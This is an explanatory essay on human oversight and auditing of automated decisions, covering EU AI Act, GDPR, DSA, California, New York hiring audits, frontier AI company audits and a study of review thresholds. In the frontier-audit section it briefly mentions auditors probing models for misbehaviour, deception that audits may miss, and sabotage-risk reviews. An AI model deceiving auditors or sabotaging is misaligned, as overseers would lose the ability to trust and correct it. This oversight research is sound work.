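The AI Act's oversight rule applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Developers must enable the people in charge to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

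Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at every output. If software ranks 5,000 job applicants, the article does not by itself stop a recruiter from reading only the top 50. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, but they are exempt from the rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

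Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that their overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as Yorke explains in *Beyond accuracy* (2026). The Act also makes developers test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and declare how accurate the systems are. It sets no numerical limit on how many errors an overseer may miss, though a court might well decide that missing nine in ten was not "effective" oversight.

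These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies can generally keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, until they significantly change its design. Developers update AI systems often, so many systems may not stay exempt for long.

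### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further for some decisions about individuals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In those cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

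An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose all the factors behind it or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decision, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

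The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the dispute, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when an applicant's score was low. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

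Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the ruling depends heavily on that finding about refusals. The court did not say how often a bank's staff would have to depart from the score before the score stopped being the real decision. Still, under the ruling, a reviewer's behaviour matters more than their job title, and a lender can measure that behaviour by counting how often its staff approve applicants with low scores.

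### Complaints to platforms and denials of health care

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement only after a user complains. A platform may remove a post automatically, but it must decide any complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not by automated means alone. The law sets no minimum number of moderators and doesn't specify whether a supervisor must read each complaint or may oversee software that sorts them.

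Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional has to make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Software can still approve care by itself, which reduces the human workload and reserves reviewers for decisions where a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment.

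| Rule | When a person must be involved | Who that person must be |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Able to monitor, override and stop the system | Someone with competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm every match, with exceptions | People with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In every significant decision, or on request where an exception applies | Not specified in the article |
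| Digital Services Act | When a user complains | Appropriately qualified staff |
| California health insurance law | In every denial based on medical necessity | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue |

Suppose a Californian insurer's software recommends 600 denials a day. Ten doctors with six productive hours each could spend six minutes on every case, while one doctor would have 36 seconds. A doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in 36 seconds, so relying on one doctor probably breaks the law. But a regulator who saw only the signatures could not tell which arrangement the insurer used. California's deadlines for these decisions limit how long the patient waits, but they don't stop a doctor from deciding too fast.

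### Can a human safeguard make things worse?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

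Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Much of his evidence concerns the automation bias described earlier, but he also shows that people who overrule an algorithm often make the decision worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm to its overseers doesn't reliably help, since explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

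Green's second objection is that the safeguard makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that must never change a sentence. If the score may change one, courts need to know whether it is accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion doesn't settle.

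Human oversight also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators and said the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have done better, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would prevent the common mistake of adding a human reviewer to a system the agency should not have bought.

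The first objection is stronger for some tasks than others. Many of the studies Green cites concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made. But a caseworker can check whether an AI-drafted letter gives the right income. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The second objection applies even when reviewers are competent, because a leader can blame them as easily as careless ones.

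### Someone to appeal to

Even a reviewer who catches few errors can give people someone to appeal to. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that oversight can serve accountability and empathy as well as accuracy. An AI system can't compensate a victim, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it, so the law has to hold people responsible. A person can also respond to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that the student looks after younger siblings, and extends a deadline.

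This is a good reply to Green where people appeal, because the reviewer doesn't have to predict better than the algorithm. The person appealing can supply a fact that the system never had. OQ, for example, wanted SCHUFA to erase information that she said was wrong. A competent employee could have investigated that claim without knowing how to predict loan repayments.

This argument is a weaker defence of having someone sign every decision, because the signer has been given no new information. Appeals also rely on people the system may already have harmed to start the process, and Green points out that many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. A clerk who can't change the result is of little use to them. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves the aims they describe, in part because it has no rules on how long oversight should last.

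An agency could address much of both arguments by naming a caseworker with the power to reverse a decision and a senior official who is accountable for the choice of system. According to Yorke, the British government's public records of its algorithms name an accountable role instead of an individual. This keeps the record accurate when staff change.

### Who audits hiring software in New York

Finding out whether a system treats women or older people worse on average requires an audit, because reviewing individual decisions can't show this. Under the AI Act, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Outside assessors, which national authorities must designate, will mainly assess biometric systems and AI in regulated products.

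New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit from an outside auditor and publish a summary. It was the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but doesn't need a licence. The employer or vendor normally pays for the audit.

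These audits examine outputs only as totals. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group and divides that rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score. It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would not reveal that a tool rejects everyone over 50. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates, because software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group.

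Few employers have published audits. A Cornell University study found that only 18 of 391 employers complied, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

Some of the missing employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so a company can avoid the audit by saying that a recruiter gives the score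 no more weight than the interview. Green describes this kind of loophole, in which a nominal human role makes scrutiny of the algorithm unnecessary.

The city has done little to check such claims. In December 2025 the state's comptroller, its chief financial watchdog, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

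The agency relied mainly on complaints. But the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), points out that applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The agency could start by asking a random sample of large employers which tools they use and how recruiters weigh the results.

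### Auditing the most advanced AI companies

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is much harder to audit than a hiring tool. It runs many models at once, changes them often and keeps most of the relevant information secret. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators get access only if the company chooses to grant it, usually under a confidential contract. The paper proposes auditing the whole company, at four levels of assurance. An auditor who tests only the public chatbot might correctly find it safe but never learn about an internal agent with far broader permissions.

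| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, limited internal information | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, interviews, some access to the models' workings | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
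| 3 | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They want level-1 audits for advanced AI in general and level-2 audits soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They think METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did one of the first level-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

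Even at level 1, auditors read documents, put their own test questions to the system, try to make it misbehave and can switch off its safety classifiers. At level 2 they also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The level-1 methods don't include reading a random sample of real conversations, so a level-1 audit can show what a system is capable of but not how often it goes wrong in use. At the wages assumed earlier, reading 300,000 conversations would cost about $50,000, a sixth of the price of the cheapest level-1 audit. Experts would charge much more, and the auditor would need strict privacy rules.

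A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, but they admit that an auditor may still soften a finding to keep a client. They want the industry to move away from direct payment by the audited company, and at level 3 the money would have to come from elsewhere. One possible source is a fund financed by a levy on all the companies.

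Qualified people are also scarce. An auditor needs to understand AI testing, security and corporate governance, and may need specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Many of the best experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. It would also create an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to question their cost estimates, but an audit without access or independence would still be of little use.

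### Which outputs reach the reviewer

A public body could hire well-trained reviewers, give them full authority and still send them almost none of its mistakes. In November 2026 Yorke showed how easily this can happen. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

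Yorke then applied one hypothetical review rule to all eight configurations. A person would check any label with a model confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 41.0% of outputs in one configuration and 0.9% in another.

The default configuration got about 365 labels wrong by the human standard, and the rule would have sent roughly 240 of them to reviewers. A configuration that reasoned step by step got about 378 wrong, and reviewers would have seen fewer than ten of them. A manager who knew only that both configurations were about 69% accurate and that people checked uncertain cases could not tell that one of them had almost no human review.

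Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons first, the program may read the model's confidence before the model has settled on an answer. The study also covered only one task and one model, and involved no reviewers. But an agency could make the same technical mistake, and its staff might welcome the short queue as a sign that the system was working well.

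If people had reviewed only the cases on which the configurations disagreed, they would have missed 191 questions that all eight configurations labelled the same way but the human coders labelled differently. Some of these may not be errors, since a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare. A reviewer would need to see them to decide.

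Yorke also compared 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. Both sets call for testing and human oversight but let agencies and developers choose most of the measures and thresholds. One British framework gives the example of a threshold where reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The documents don't consistently require anyone to report how a system selects outputs for review, or how that selection changes when someone rewrites the instructions.

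Yorke proposes a short record for each system, covering which version the agency tested, how it selects outputs for review and who must act on problems. Nobody has tested whether such records improve decisions. The agency should also have someone read a few labels that the rule did not flag. A random sample of 20 from the version that reasoned step by step would have contained about six that differed from the human coders' labels.
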